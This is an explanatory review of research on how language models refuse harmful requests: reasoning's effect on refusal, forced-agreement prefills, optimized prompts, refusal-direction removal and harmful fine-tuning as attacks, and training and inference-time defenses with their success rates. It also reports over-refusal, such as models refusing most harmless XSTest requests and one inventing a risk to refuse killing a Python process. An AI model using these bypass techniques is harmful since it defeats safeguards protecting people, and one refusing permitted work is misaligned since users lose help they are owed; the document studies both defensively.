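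Reasoning before the answer could help a model escape a forced refusal or make it more likely to refuse. Developers reward reasoning models for correct final answers, which teaches the models to recheck earlier steps, so a model might drop a bad start as it would drop a mistake in algebra. But the model also builds on the reasoning it has already written. If a forced start leads to a second sentence supporting the refusal, a third becomes more likely, and the answer then follows a long argument for refusing instead of a few words.

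### Resampling the reasoning sentence by sentence

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) measured how much refusal depends on the reasoning. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, a model wrote five chains of thought and five answers after each one. A judge that saw only the request and the answer scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (detailed, convincing compliance). The table shows the average score and the average standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores for one request vary.

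| Model | Average score | Variation, same request | Variation, same request and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning fixed removed nearly all of the variation in scores for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so the finished reasoning almost determines the answer. About half of the variation remained for the two DeepSeek models, which are distilled, meaning they learned by imitating the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Some of that remaining variation may come from differences in the quality of harmful answers, since the score also rises with detail.

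The researchers split chains of thought into sentences to find where the reasoning determines the outcome. They had the model continue ten times from the request alone, ten times with the first sentence of reasoning added, ten times with the first two, and so on. Once all ten continuations from a point have the same outcome, the reasoning up to that point has determined it.

This method only works on requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with. If a model always refuses a request, all ten continuations are refusals from every starting point, and the method can't distinguish a decision made before the reasoning from one made halfway through. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore kept only requests with a standard deviation of at least 0.43 across all answers and at most 0.03, on average, among answers that shared a chain of thought. If every score were 0 or 1, the first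 threshold would mean that at least a quarter of the answers went each way. The second means that the reasoning almost fully determined the answer.

On 32 such requests, the variation in the distilled Llama model fell sharply within the first few sentences, and often after just one, while in GPT-OSS-20B it fell gradually over the whole chain of thought. Training may explain the difference, because OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to reason about written safety policies, while the distilled model only imitated another model's reasoning. But the models also differ in size. Since all these requests were close calls, the first sentence may have much less effect on requests that the model reliably refuses.

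### The effect of the first sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues then forced the distilled Llama model to open with single sentences taken from its own reasoning, and sampled 15 replies after each. For a request about identity theft, the average score was 0.98 after an opening that treated the crime as something the model was trying to work out, and 0.00 after one that noted that someone was asking about it. The same two openings led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in the distilled Qwen model, which had the same teacher.

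The paper lists 28 such openings for six requests. Grouping them by wording gives these averages:

| First sentence of the reasoning | Number of sentences | Distilled Llama 8B | Distilled Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that someone is asking | 9 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Takes up the task in the first person | 19 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

All nine sentences in the first group led to almost complete refusal, with no score above 0.07 on Llama or 0.15 on Qwen, although none of them contains a refusal. The second group ranged from 0 to 0.99 on Llama, so first-person wording does not guarantee compliance. Its three lowest-scoring sentences also mention a user or a query. The model may more readily judge a request after its reasoning has presented the request as someone else's. These are selected examples, so the averages only illustrate the pattern.

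Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models*, found a related effect with first-person commitments, wording that presents the task as something the model has agreed to do. With this wording, all nine models tested refused fewer of 520 harmful requests. Reasoning grew from an average of 9 steps to 17, and the first safety concern moved from step 3 to step 9, or from a third of the way through to just over half.

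In a 14-billion-parameter model, the commitments almost eliminated typical refusal phrases but left ethical terms about as common as before, so the model still wrote about ethics but seldom declined. However, the experiment did not test a forced opening, because Huang and colleagues put the commitments in the user's prompt, not in the model's reasoning.

### How early most outcomes are settled

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied a broader set of 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether each of four models would ultimately refuse, using only the model's internal state at the first reasoning token. Its balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The token itself was a much poorer predictor. The outcome is therefore fairly predictable before the model writes any visible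 argument, but the reasoning that follows might still change it.

A second test cut the reasoning off at different points and sampled eight answers from each. If q is the share of answers that refuse, then

disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

Disagreement is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. With only the first 20% of the reasoning, it averaged below 0.2, roughly what a 95–5 split would give. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome. However, the measure shows only that answers from the same cut agree with each other, and a later sentence could still reverse them all.

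They also looked for places where the reasoning switched between favoring refusal and favoring compliance. About 74% of these switches came when at least 95% of sampled answers already went the same way. The answer may therefore be mostly settled before text that reads like deliberation appears. This is compatible with the gradual change in GPT-OSS-20B, which Yamaguchi and colleagues observed only on requests chosen because the reasoning affected the answer.

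Turning reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. With reasoning on, three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often, so reasoning did not improve the models' judgment overall.

Larger commercial models show a similarly small effect. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that turning reasoning on changed the share of requests declined by at most 1.5 percentage points in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall rate. In Qwen3-32B, the clearer change was in wording, with unexplained refusals falling from 18.3% to 8.9% of the total.

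Decisions about using software tools follow the same pattern. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) could sometimes read such a decision from a model's activations before the model wrote any reasoning. When they altered the activations to change the decision, the model's reasoning often justified the new decision.

### Refusal that fades as the reasoning ends

A model can also reason toward a refusal and then fail to give one. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to recognize refusals from a model's internal state and applied it at every token up to the end of the reasoning. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the classifier's refusal score rose to a plateau about as high as in safer models. It then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, which form the fixed marker that closes the reasoning. Safer models,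 such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent.

The score may partly reflect a harmful subject rather than refusal alone, because the classifier was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones. Yin and colleagues found stronger evidence by intervening on attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions. A small set of heads lowered the score at the end of the reasoning. Disabling a few of them brought the attack success rate below 10%, which suggests that these heads do suppress refusal.

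*First Token Matters* reports a loss of refusal at the start of the reasoning instead of the end, in some of the same distilled models. Their refusal signal fell sharply at the first token they wrote, compared with ordinary chat models from the same families. Both results could be right, because the score that Yin and colleagues measured rises during the reasoning before it falls. The two studies also measured refusal differently, one in the last layer and the other averaged over all layers.

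### Refusing in the reasoning or in the answer

A model's reasoning can disagree with its answer. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes unsafe reasoning followed by a refusal, and harmless-looking reasoning followed by a harmful answer. In an example of the first from *TRACE* (2026), Qwen3-8B set out ways to evade drug testing in its reasoning and then declined to answer. A test that scores only answers would count this as an ordinary refusal.

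When forced to agree in their reasoning, several of the models that Struppek and colleagues tested often did not refuse until the answer. But GPT-OSS-120B usually began refusing within the reasoning, briefly explaining why it could not allow the request.

Results from Peng and colleagues give a rough idea of how much it helps to let a model reason further before it answers. They inserted another model's unsafe reasoning into two distilled models that had already been trained with standard reinforcement learning, including rewards for safety. When they supplied only the beginning and the models continued the reasoning, 79.2% of the Llama model's answers and 80.5% of the Qwen model's were safe. When they supplied all of the reasoning and the models had to answer immediately, 70.3% and 73.5% were safe. Further reasoning therefore raised the share of safe answers by 7 to 9 percentage points,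 but most of the safe answers did not depend on it.

A forced start reduced safety more in models without this extra training. A distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave safe answers to 72.2% of harmful requests on its own, but to only 35.1% when it had to continue from 200 words of reasoning by the least safe model in its family.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) separated the two stages in the distilled Llama model, using 100 harmful requests it normally refused. The researchers pushed the model's activations away from refusal along the refusal direction and varied the reasoning that came before the answer.

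| Reasoning before the answer | Activations pushed | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original, refusing | No | 0% |
| Original, refusing | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Newly written during the push | Yes | 94% |
| Written during an earlier push | No | 48% |

With its original reasoning in place, the model refused 61% of the requests despite the push. In the last row, the researchers inserted reasoning that the model had written during the push, but did not alter its activations while it answered. The model then complied with 48% of requests and refused the rest, so the answer stage can produce a refusal that the reasoning does not support. Yang and colleagues did not test removing the reasoning without the push, and that removal alone may account for part of the rise in compliance from 39% to 70%. The percentages also come from a single small model.

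### Forced refusals within the reasoning

The model wrote the original reasoning in that experiment itself, so keeping that reasoning fixed does not test a forced refusal. *First Token Matters* provides the closest measurement on harmless requests. It forced the reasoning to begin with a short safety reminder. The table shows the effect of an eight-token reminder, in percent.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
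|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B | 37.3 → 10.5 | 5.2 → 22.4 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 49.2 → 24.6 | 13.2 → 38.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 → 0.3 | 1.6 → 6.0 |

A single-token reminder reduced the distilled Llama model's harmful answers to 4.5%, and longer reminders were not consistently better. The models still answered most harmless requests. But a reminder to think about safety leaves the model free to answer or refuse, so it should be much easier to escape than a refusal.

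Peng and colleagues forced reasoning to begin with a plain refusal on harmless requests, as part of training a model to abandon such refusals. In their example, the user asks how to kill a Python process, and the forced reasoning begins with the claim that the question is unsafe and the model should refuse. A model with standard training then invented a risk of unauthorized access and refused in its answer too. The model trained to escape explained how to stop the process. Its reasoning moved on to "alternative solutions" that were the help the user wanted, without ever describing the refusal as a mistake.

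One example cannot show how often either outcome occurs. A fuller test would force a refusal at the start of the reasoning in some replies. In others, it would let the model reason freely until it decided to help, then force an apology at the start of the answer, so that the forced words would contradict the model's own conclusion.

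## Which training makes refusal last beyond the first few tokens?

The most effective training uses replies that begin to comply and then refuse. In several tests, it cut the rate of harmful answers after a forced agreement from about half or more to under 5%. This trains models to recover after starting to comply, which is different from completing a refusal they have already begun. Most other methods for making refusal last beyond the first few tokens also train recovery, and their main drawback is over-refusal.

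### Completing a refusal and returning to one

Ordinary safety training already teaches a model to complete refusals. If x is a harmful request and r is the refusal the model should give, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is:

loss = −Σ log P(rᵢ | x, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Each term in the training loss covers one token of the refusal, given the request and the refusal tokens before it, so every term after the first few trains the model to continue a refusal it has started. Forced refusals of harmful requests rarely fail in unaltered models, so researchers have had little reason to develop special training for them.

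This loss has no term for a refusal that comes after the start of a harmful answer. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, looked for such refusals in Llama 3 8B Instruct, using 800 queries from six kinds of attack. The model wrote a refusal phrase within the first five tokens of 478 replies, and after the fifth token in only two.

### Replies that start to comply and then refuse

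Qi and colleagues added the missing case in 2024. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model saw the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and had to write the refusal straight after them:

loss = 0.2 × [−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + 0.8 × [−log P(y′ | x′)]

Half the time k was 0, which makes the example an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term covers harmless requests x′ with answers y′ that the model wrote before this training, so that it would keep answering them the same way. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

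| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forced agreement, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Forced agreement, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimized text added to the prompt, first set of requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimized text added to the prompt, second set | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, first set | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, third set | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The training examples imitate a forced agreement, and the training cut harmful answers in that case by more than 90%. It also reduced harmful answers under attacks that change only the prompt or how the software picks tokens, probably because these attacks also work by getting the model past its usual opening.

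The training reduced general usefulness slightly. In a comparison with an older OpenAI model, the judge preferred the trained model's replies 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training. That test uses general instructions, so it is a poor measure of over-refusal. The trained model also kept more of its safety when the researchers fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make it unsafe.

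### A refusal at every position

Yuan and colleagues first released their method, decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), in July 2024. It uses the same kind of recovery example and adds a second term:

loss = −log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − Σ log P("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

The added term sums over every position t in the harmful answer, so it trains the model to switch to refusing at each token, whereas a recovery example trains the switch at only one point. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model does not learn to write them.

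Suppose a developer wants a model to keep the ending of a detective novel secret. The user asks who did it, the unwanted answer is "The culprit is the gardener", and the refusal is "Sorry, I can't reveal the ending". If each word is one token and k is 3, the first term trains the model to follow "The culprit is" with the whole refusal. The second term trains the model to produce "Sorry" as the next word at five points, which are the start of the response and after "The", "The culprit", "The culprit is" and "The culprit is the".

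Suppose the model already gives "sorry" a probability of 50% at the start but only 1% at the other four positions. The second term is then −ln 0.5 − 4 ln 0.01, or about 0.7 + 18.4. About 96% of that total comes from the four later positions, which ordinary refusal training never covers.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two terms by training the Llama 3 70B base model on 60,000 ordinary instructions and 3,000 harmful requests. They then judged by hand its replies to six kinds of attack. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for three of the attacks and the average for all six.

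| Training | Request hidden in a coding task | Prompt rewritten by another model | Request posed as text to complete | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0 | 76.0 | 95.0 | 70.6 |
| Recovery examples only | 88.0 | 78.0 | 25.0 | 47.3 |
| "Sorry" at every position only | 28.0 | 36.0 | 5.0 | 14.6 |
| Both | 21.5 | 24.0 | 4.0 | 8.8 |

The second row is essentially Qi and colleagues' method, and Yuan and colleagues report the same figures for it in a separate comparison. Recovery examples helped greatly when the model was completing a text but did not help against requests hidden in code. In the code attack, the harmful content appears only after the code reaches a certain length. As expected, a model trained to switch to a refusal at every position resisted this attack better.

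The trained model usually stopped before giving any help. When the researchers counted every reply with a harmful step as a failure, even if a refusal followed, the average failure rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%. The average score on three tests of usefulness barely fell, from 81.9 to 81.4. Llama 3 70B Instruct, which already had Meta's safety training, improved from 34.9% to 2.2%, with a slightly larger loss of usefulness (89.3 to 87.0).

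Over-refusal was a much bigger problem. On XSTest, refusals of safe requests rose from 18.8% with ordinary refusal training to 64.0% with DeRTa. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data brought the rate down to 18.0% but raised the average attack success rate to 13.2%. The researchers measured over-refusal on the rest of XSTest, so the model may have learned the style of that test set and could refuse borderline requests from elsewhere more often.

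Yuan and colleagues also tried a forced opening that declined the harmful request and then offered to answer anyway. Their DeRTa-trained model stayed safe on every query. They give no figure for a model with ordinary training, so it is unclear how much DeRTa contributed.

### Discarding the reply

A model that starts a harmful answer and then refuses usually leaves the start of that answer on the screen. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave models a special reset token. When the model writes it, the software shows the user only what follows. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model recognize that the request was harmful.

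The first stage of training uses a safe reply y⁺ and an unsafe reply y⁻ to the same request:

loss = −log P(reset, y⁺ | x, start of y⁻) − log P(y⁺ | x)

A safety classifier chooses the start of y⁻ by checking random beginnings of the unsafe reply until it finds one that is already unsafe. In the detective example, "The culprit is" doesn't reveal the ending, so the classifier should reject it and select "The culprit is the gardener". The model learns to follow that beginning with the reset token and then "Sorry, I can't reveal the ending", and the user sees only this last sentence.

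This stage alone had little effect. Llama 3 8B reset in only 0.2% of its replies to the safety tests. The researchers then used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a better reply relative to a worse one. They built two kinds of pair, shown here with the detective example:

| Better reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|
| "The culprit is the gardener", reset, "Sorry, I can't reveal the ending" | "The culprit is the gardener" |
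| "Sorry, I can't reveal the ending" | "Sorry, I", reset, "The culprit is the gardener" |

The pair in the lower row trains the model to complete a refusal by penalizing it for abandoning one to give an unsafe answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues included such pairs to discourage unnecessary resets. Not every safe reply in their data was a refusal, and they did not test how much these pairs contributed.

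After this stage, Llama reset in 49.9% of its replies to the safety tests. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies for models trained on the same data without and with the reset token.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests | 5.2 → 1.5 | 10.8 → 6.1 |
| Forced agreement | 85.0 → 2.6 | 50.4 → 11.6 |
| Optimized text added to the prompt | 62.5 → 16.5 | 77.0 → 32.0 |
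| The same, also optimized to prevent resets | 73.0 → 21.0 | 82.0 → 27.5 |
| Long prompts in the style of handwritten jailbreaks | 84.0 → 37.0 | 82.0 → 60.0 |

When forced to begin by agreeing, Llama reset 98.9% of the time, which explains the low rate of harmful answers. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

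Many of the resets must have been unnecessary, because Llama reset in half of its replies to ordinary harmful requests, while the version without the token answered only 5.2% of them unsafely. On these requests, users waited about a second longer for the first visible word, and the system produced 12% less usable text in the same time. The models almost never reset on tests unrelated to safety.

The results also depend on users being unable to block the reset token. A company can enforce this on its own servers, but anyone running an open-weight model can set the token's probability to zero.

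### Deleting only the harmful part

Discarding the whole reply makes sense when the whole request is harmful, but *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that it is wasteful when a model has written pages of acceptable text and then a single toxic phrase. The paper proposes going back to any point in the reply and replacing only the harmful part. Sel, Keshava and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) that the method's training data lowered the quality of answers. A model trained on that data won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary version.

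Sel and colleagues instead have the model write a token that states how many of the preceding tokens to delete. They first insert harmful passages into good answers and train the model to delete them and continue with the original text. In reinforcement learning, a judge model then scores the model's own replies:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| No violation, or a violation followed by a good correction | +1.0 |
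| A violation followed by a poor correction | −0.2 |
| An unnecessary deletion | −0.5 |
| A violation with no deletion | −1.0 |

This training teaches the model to return to a safe answer, which need not be a refusal. Across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the rate of harmful answers to ordinary harmful requests fell from 24–28% to 1–2%. When an attack inserted harmful material after a harmless start, the rate fell from 68–81% to 3–7%. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than about 0.3 percentage points.

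The first stage of training was enough for the model to resist the inserted material, with harmful answers in 3% to 6% of cases, but this attack closely resembles the training examples. On ordinary harmful requests, the model still gave harmful answers 14% to 17% of the time after the first stage, and it needed reinforcement learning to reduce that to 1% or 2%.

When Sel and colleagues blocked the deletion tokens, the rate of harmful answers to ordinary requests rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the original model. A user who can block these tokens can therefore remove most of the protection.

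Sel and colleagues' results for optimized prompts and varied sampling settings need more caution. Their four figures for the untreated model are identical to those Qi and colleagues published for Llama 2 7B Chat, but Sel and colleagues list only Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. The figures before and after training may therefore come from different models.

### Protecting the opening during later training

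Qi and colleagues' other remedy accepts that refusal depends on the first few tokens and protects them when a customer fine-tunes the model. Let ρₜ be the current probability of the token at position t, divided by its probability in the original aligned model. The loss is:

loss = −Σ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log ρₜ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The constant β controls how strongly the loss keeps each position close to the original model. The loss multiplies each token's ordinary fine-tuning gradient by 2/(1 + ρ^β), where ρ is the token's probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the original. Both ρ and this weight are 1 when fine-tuning begins. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, the weight is about 0.02 at the second to fifth positions, so training nearly stops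 there, but it is still 0.89 from the sixth position on.

The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after three kinds of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B, ordinary loss | Llama 2 7B, constrained | Gemma 7B, ordinary loss | Gemma 7B, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| A new, obedient persona | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

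Both models still learned ordinary tasks under the constraint, and the only noticeable loss was in Llama's math. After fine-tuning on math word problems, Llama solved 37.4% of them with the constraint and 41.7% without it, while Gemma did equally well either way.

This loss preserves the model's tendency to open with a refusal but doesn't train completion or recovery, so it should not help once someone has forced a different opening. It should also do little against the refuse-then-comply fine-tuning by Kazdan and colleagues, which mainly changes later tokens, where the constraint is weak.

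### Varied forced agreements in training

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, use recovery training as one part of a defense against a different attack, in which someone edits an open-weight model to remove its refusal direction. Their loss has four weighted parts, which make the refusal direction harder to find, preserve the model's existing refusals, preserve its answers to harmless requests, and train it to refuse after a forced agreement.

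For the last part, they wrote 86 short agreements in different styles, from formal sentences to headings. At every training step, they followed each harmful request with a new randomly chosen agreement, then the original model's refusal. They used only requests that the original model had refused, so this part adds no new refusals.

The test used agreements that were not among the 86. Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, training lowered the average harm score under forced agreement from 0.339 to 0.036, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 0.101 to 0.022. Training without forced agreements lowered it only to 0.062, so including them accounts for about half of that model's improvement.

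Training with the forced agreements also made refusal more resistant to edits to the model. After the standard removal of the refusal direction, the harm score was 0.052 with this training and 0.270 without it. Practice at refusing from an unfavorable start may make refusal less dependent on any one internal signal, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

Adding the same training to another defense, ReFAT, lowered its harm score under forced agreement from 0.532 to 0.199, still worse than undefended Qwen2.5-7B's 0.101. A third defense, ART, already included training on harmful openings, yet it scored 0.302. Training on recovery examples therefore does not guarantee recovery if the rest of the training counteracts it.

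INSEP raised over-refusal in Qwen2.5-7B only slightly, from 5.1% to 6.4%, and left the model's score on a general knowledge test unchanged. Reporting over-refusal alongside harm matters because, in tests by Brugere and colleagues, a defense called LAT had an even lower average harm score under forced agreement (0.003) but made Llama 3.2 1B refuse 86% of harmless requests.

None of this training protects a model against harmful fine-tuning. After 100 steps of such fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it.

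### Deciding before replying

*ShallowDefend* takes the opposite approach and has the model decide before it replies. The model first writes one line about what the user really wants and another stating whether it will comply or refuse. *ShallowDefend* trained two models this way, using reinforcement learning on a mix of harmless conversations and ones that led up to a harmful request over several turns. The model earned a reward if its final decision was right and it wrote a reply. Without the second condition, it could have earned the reward by announcing a refusal and stopping.

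The table compares the models in their original form, when instructed to use this format, and after training. All figures except MT-Bench scores are percentages.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B: original | Instructed | Trained | Qwen3-8B: original | Instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to attacks | 59.9 | 66.3 | 90.4 | 46.1 | 71.8 | 93.4 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.0 | 8.0 | 20.4 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 26.4 |
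| Harmless requests refused, XSB | 30.0 | 33.8 | 54.4 | 15.6 | 37.9 | 56.8 |
| MT-Bench | 6.20 | 5.61 | 5.86 | 6.08 | 7.33 | 7.36 |

Training greatly increased safety but also made the models refuse more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, a second set of requests that look harmful. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed, but those tests bypass the assessment and decision, so they show only that the training did not damage what the models know.

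The decision mattered more for safety than the assessment. When the researchers trained Llama without the decision line, it was less safe on every test, and less safe than the original model against attacks written by people. Leaving out the assessment reduced safety much less.

The next experiment forced the decision in 104 test conversations. When the decision was to refuse, every reply was safe, even from models that had the instruction but no training. When it was to comply, the untrained models gave many harmful answers. The trained models remained much safer, and Llama was about as safe as when it made its own decision. The training had therefore changed the replies too, although the reward depended almost entirely on the decision.

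In another test, the researchers followed the forced decision to refuse with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The untrained models lost most of their safety after a few of these tokens. Trained Llama lost it gradually, but trained Qwen3 did little better than untrained Qwen3 as the inserted text grew longer. So a model that refuses very reliably when it writes the next words itself can still comply after someone else inserts the start of a harmful answer.

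### The apology or the reason?

Most refusals in training data have two parts, a stock statement such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. *Refuse without Refusal* tests which part a model should learn from. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 refusals, varying only the form of the refusals. The table gives the percentage of requests that two of the models answered, including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

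| Refusals in training | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Mistral 7B, harmful | Mistral 7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2 | 39 | 1 | 49 |
| Statement only | 3 | 48 | 5 | 56 |
| Rationale, then statement | 2 | 60 | 3 | 60 |
| Rationale only | 2 | 71 | 4 | 75 |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 4 | 80 | 6 | 83 |

Removing the statement nearly doubled the share of harmless requests that Llama answered, with little loss of safety. The loss was clearer on a second set of harmful requests. Both models answered 6% of these after training on rationales alone, compared with 2% for Llama and 0% for Mistral after training on rationales and statements. General abilities differed little between the versions.

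The rationale seems to matter more for resistance to attacks. On four jailbreak benchmarks, Mistral gave harmful answers 27% of the time after training on statements alone, 15% after rationales alone and 16% after both. For Llama, the rates were 25%, 20% and 21%.

The researchers suggest that training on stock statements teaches a model to react to surface features of the request, such as an alarming verb. A rationale has to fit the request, so the model has to learn what is wrong with that request. The same effect may help explain DeRTa's high over-refusal, since its added loss term trains the model to produce a single stock word at every position. This link is speculative because DeRTa used different models and data.

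It is less clear that training on rationales makes refusal last longer. Even if a model starts by explaining why something is dangerous, someone can still replace the first words of its response. The four benchmarks use jailbreak prompts, so they do not measure whether such a model would recover after being forced to begin by agreeing.

### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar openings?

Trained models still refuse after an opening they didn't see in training when it is another short agreement. INSEP's test openings were all new to the models. Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained on the beginnings of ordinary unsafe replies and got strong results on stock phrases of agreement. So models evidently learn something more general than a list of phrases to reject.

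The gains are weaker when the harmful text takes an unfamiliar form. Training on recovery examples left Llama 3 70B as vulnerable as before to requests hidden in code. The reset token worked least well against long jailbreak prompts, which Zhang, Chi and colleagues suspect is because those prompts were so unlike the training data. In both cases the attacker changed the prompt and the model wrote its own opening, so these results are only indirect evidence about forced openings.

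The effect of length is also uncertain. Qi and colleagues trained on up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and tested up to 40, so every test fell within the trained range. Ordinary models almost never recover after 500 tokens. Running the same test on a recovery-trained model would show whether it has learned to stop at any point or only near the beginning.

Recovery training could make a forced refusal of a harmless request harder to escape. The training raises the probability of refusing from many starting points, and the forced opening would raise it further. A model that already refuses 64% of safe XSTest requests is unlikely to abandon an apology it was forced to begin. Training it to do so requires the reverse examples, in which the model starts to refuse and then answers helpfully, as in the reinforcement learning by Peng and colleagues.

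## Can refusal be restored while the response is being written?

Software can often restore refusal partway through a harmful reply without changing the model's weights. In several models this works even after 2,500 tokens of harmful text. This means that a model forced to begin by agreeing still carries information about the harm as it continues, even though its next words don't reflect it. Other methods act before the reply or near its start, and some of these become less effective as the reply gets longer.

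### Starting the assistant's turn again

Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse right after the assistant header, the control tokens that open the assistant's turn. Zhang and colleagues' method, Any-Depth Alignment, inserts this header again in the middle of a reply and checks whether the model now refuses.

The software pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the original reply stops and the user receives the refusal. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the original reply continues unchanged. In the detective example, the copy would contain "The culprit is the", then the start of a new turn, where the model could write "Sorry, I can't reveal the ending".

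In a second version, the model processes the header, and a simple classifier called a linear probe reads the model's internal state at one of the header tokens. If the probe detects harm, the software stops the reply. This version generates no extra text.

### Results by depth

The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B refused, or a check stopped it, after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Each range covers four sets of harmful requests. The last column gives false alarms on safe XSTest requests. All figures are percentages.

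| Method | Refused or stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0–1.3 | – |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3 | – |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 95.0–99.2 | 20.6 |
| Granite Guardian, a separate safety classifier | 95.6–99.6 | 8.6 |
| Header, then a short continuation | 79.2–93.6 | 6.2 |
| Header, then the probe | 99.7–100 | 0.4 |

Gemma also refused 14.0% of the safe requests without any of these checks, and users would still see those refusals.

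The recovery-trained model was trained with Qi and colleagues' method on harmful openings of up to about 100 tokens. It still refused about half the time after 500 tokens, so it hadn't just learned to stop near the beginning. But only 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

In the open models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the probe stopped nearly 100% of harmful replies at every depth up to 2,500 tokens. The short continuation worked more than 95% of the time in most well-aligned models but did worse in a distilled DeepSeek model. The researchers could not read Claude Sonnet 4's internal state, so they added a second assistant message after the harmful text. This kept the refusal rate at 90% or higher at every depth, whereas without the added message it fell to between 0% and 15% as the text grew longer.

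A new turn also means the model no longer has to continue the sentence it was writing. The header may work partly for this reason, as well as through its association with refusal. One example with Gemma 2 gives some evidence for the association. Internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful answer, then became strongly active at the reinserted header.

### Information about harm does not guarantee refusal

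The probe's near-perfect scores on forced openings should be interpreted with some caution because its harmful training examples came from the same jailbroken GPT model as the test openings. The probe could have learned to recognize that model's style as well as the harm.

Jailbreak prompts are a better test because each model writes its own reply. The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, for four kinds of attack on 50 requests, with a check every 25 tokens.

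| Model | No defense | Header and continuation | Header and probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5 | 19.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0 | 31.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0 | 60.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The probe still worked well, so it had learned something beyond one model's style. Granite Guardian did slightly better on four of the five models, so the probe's main advantage is speed. Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, while a separate classifier needs nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token reply. An attack counted as a failure if any check stopped it, even after some harmful text had appeared.

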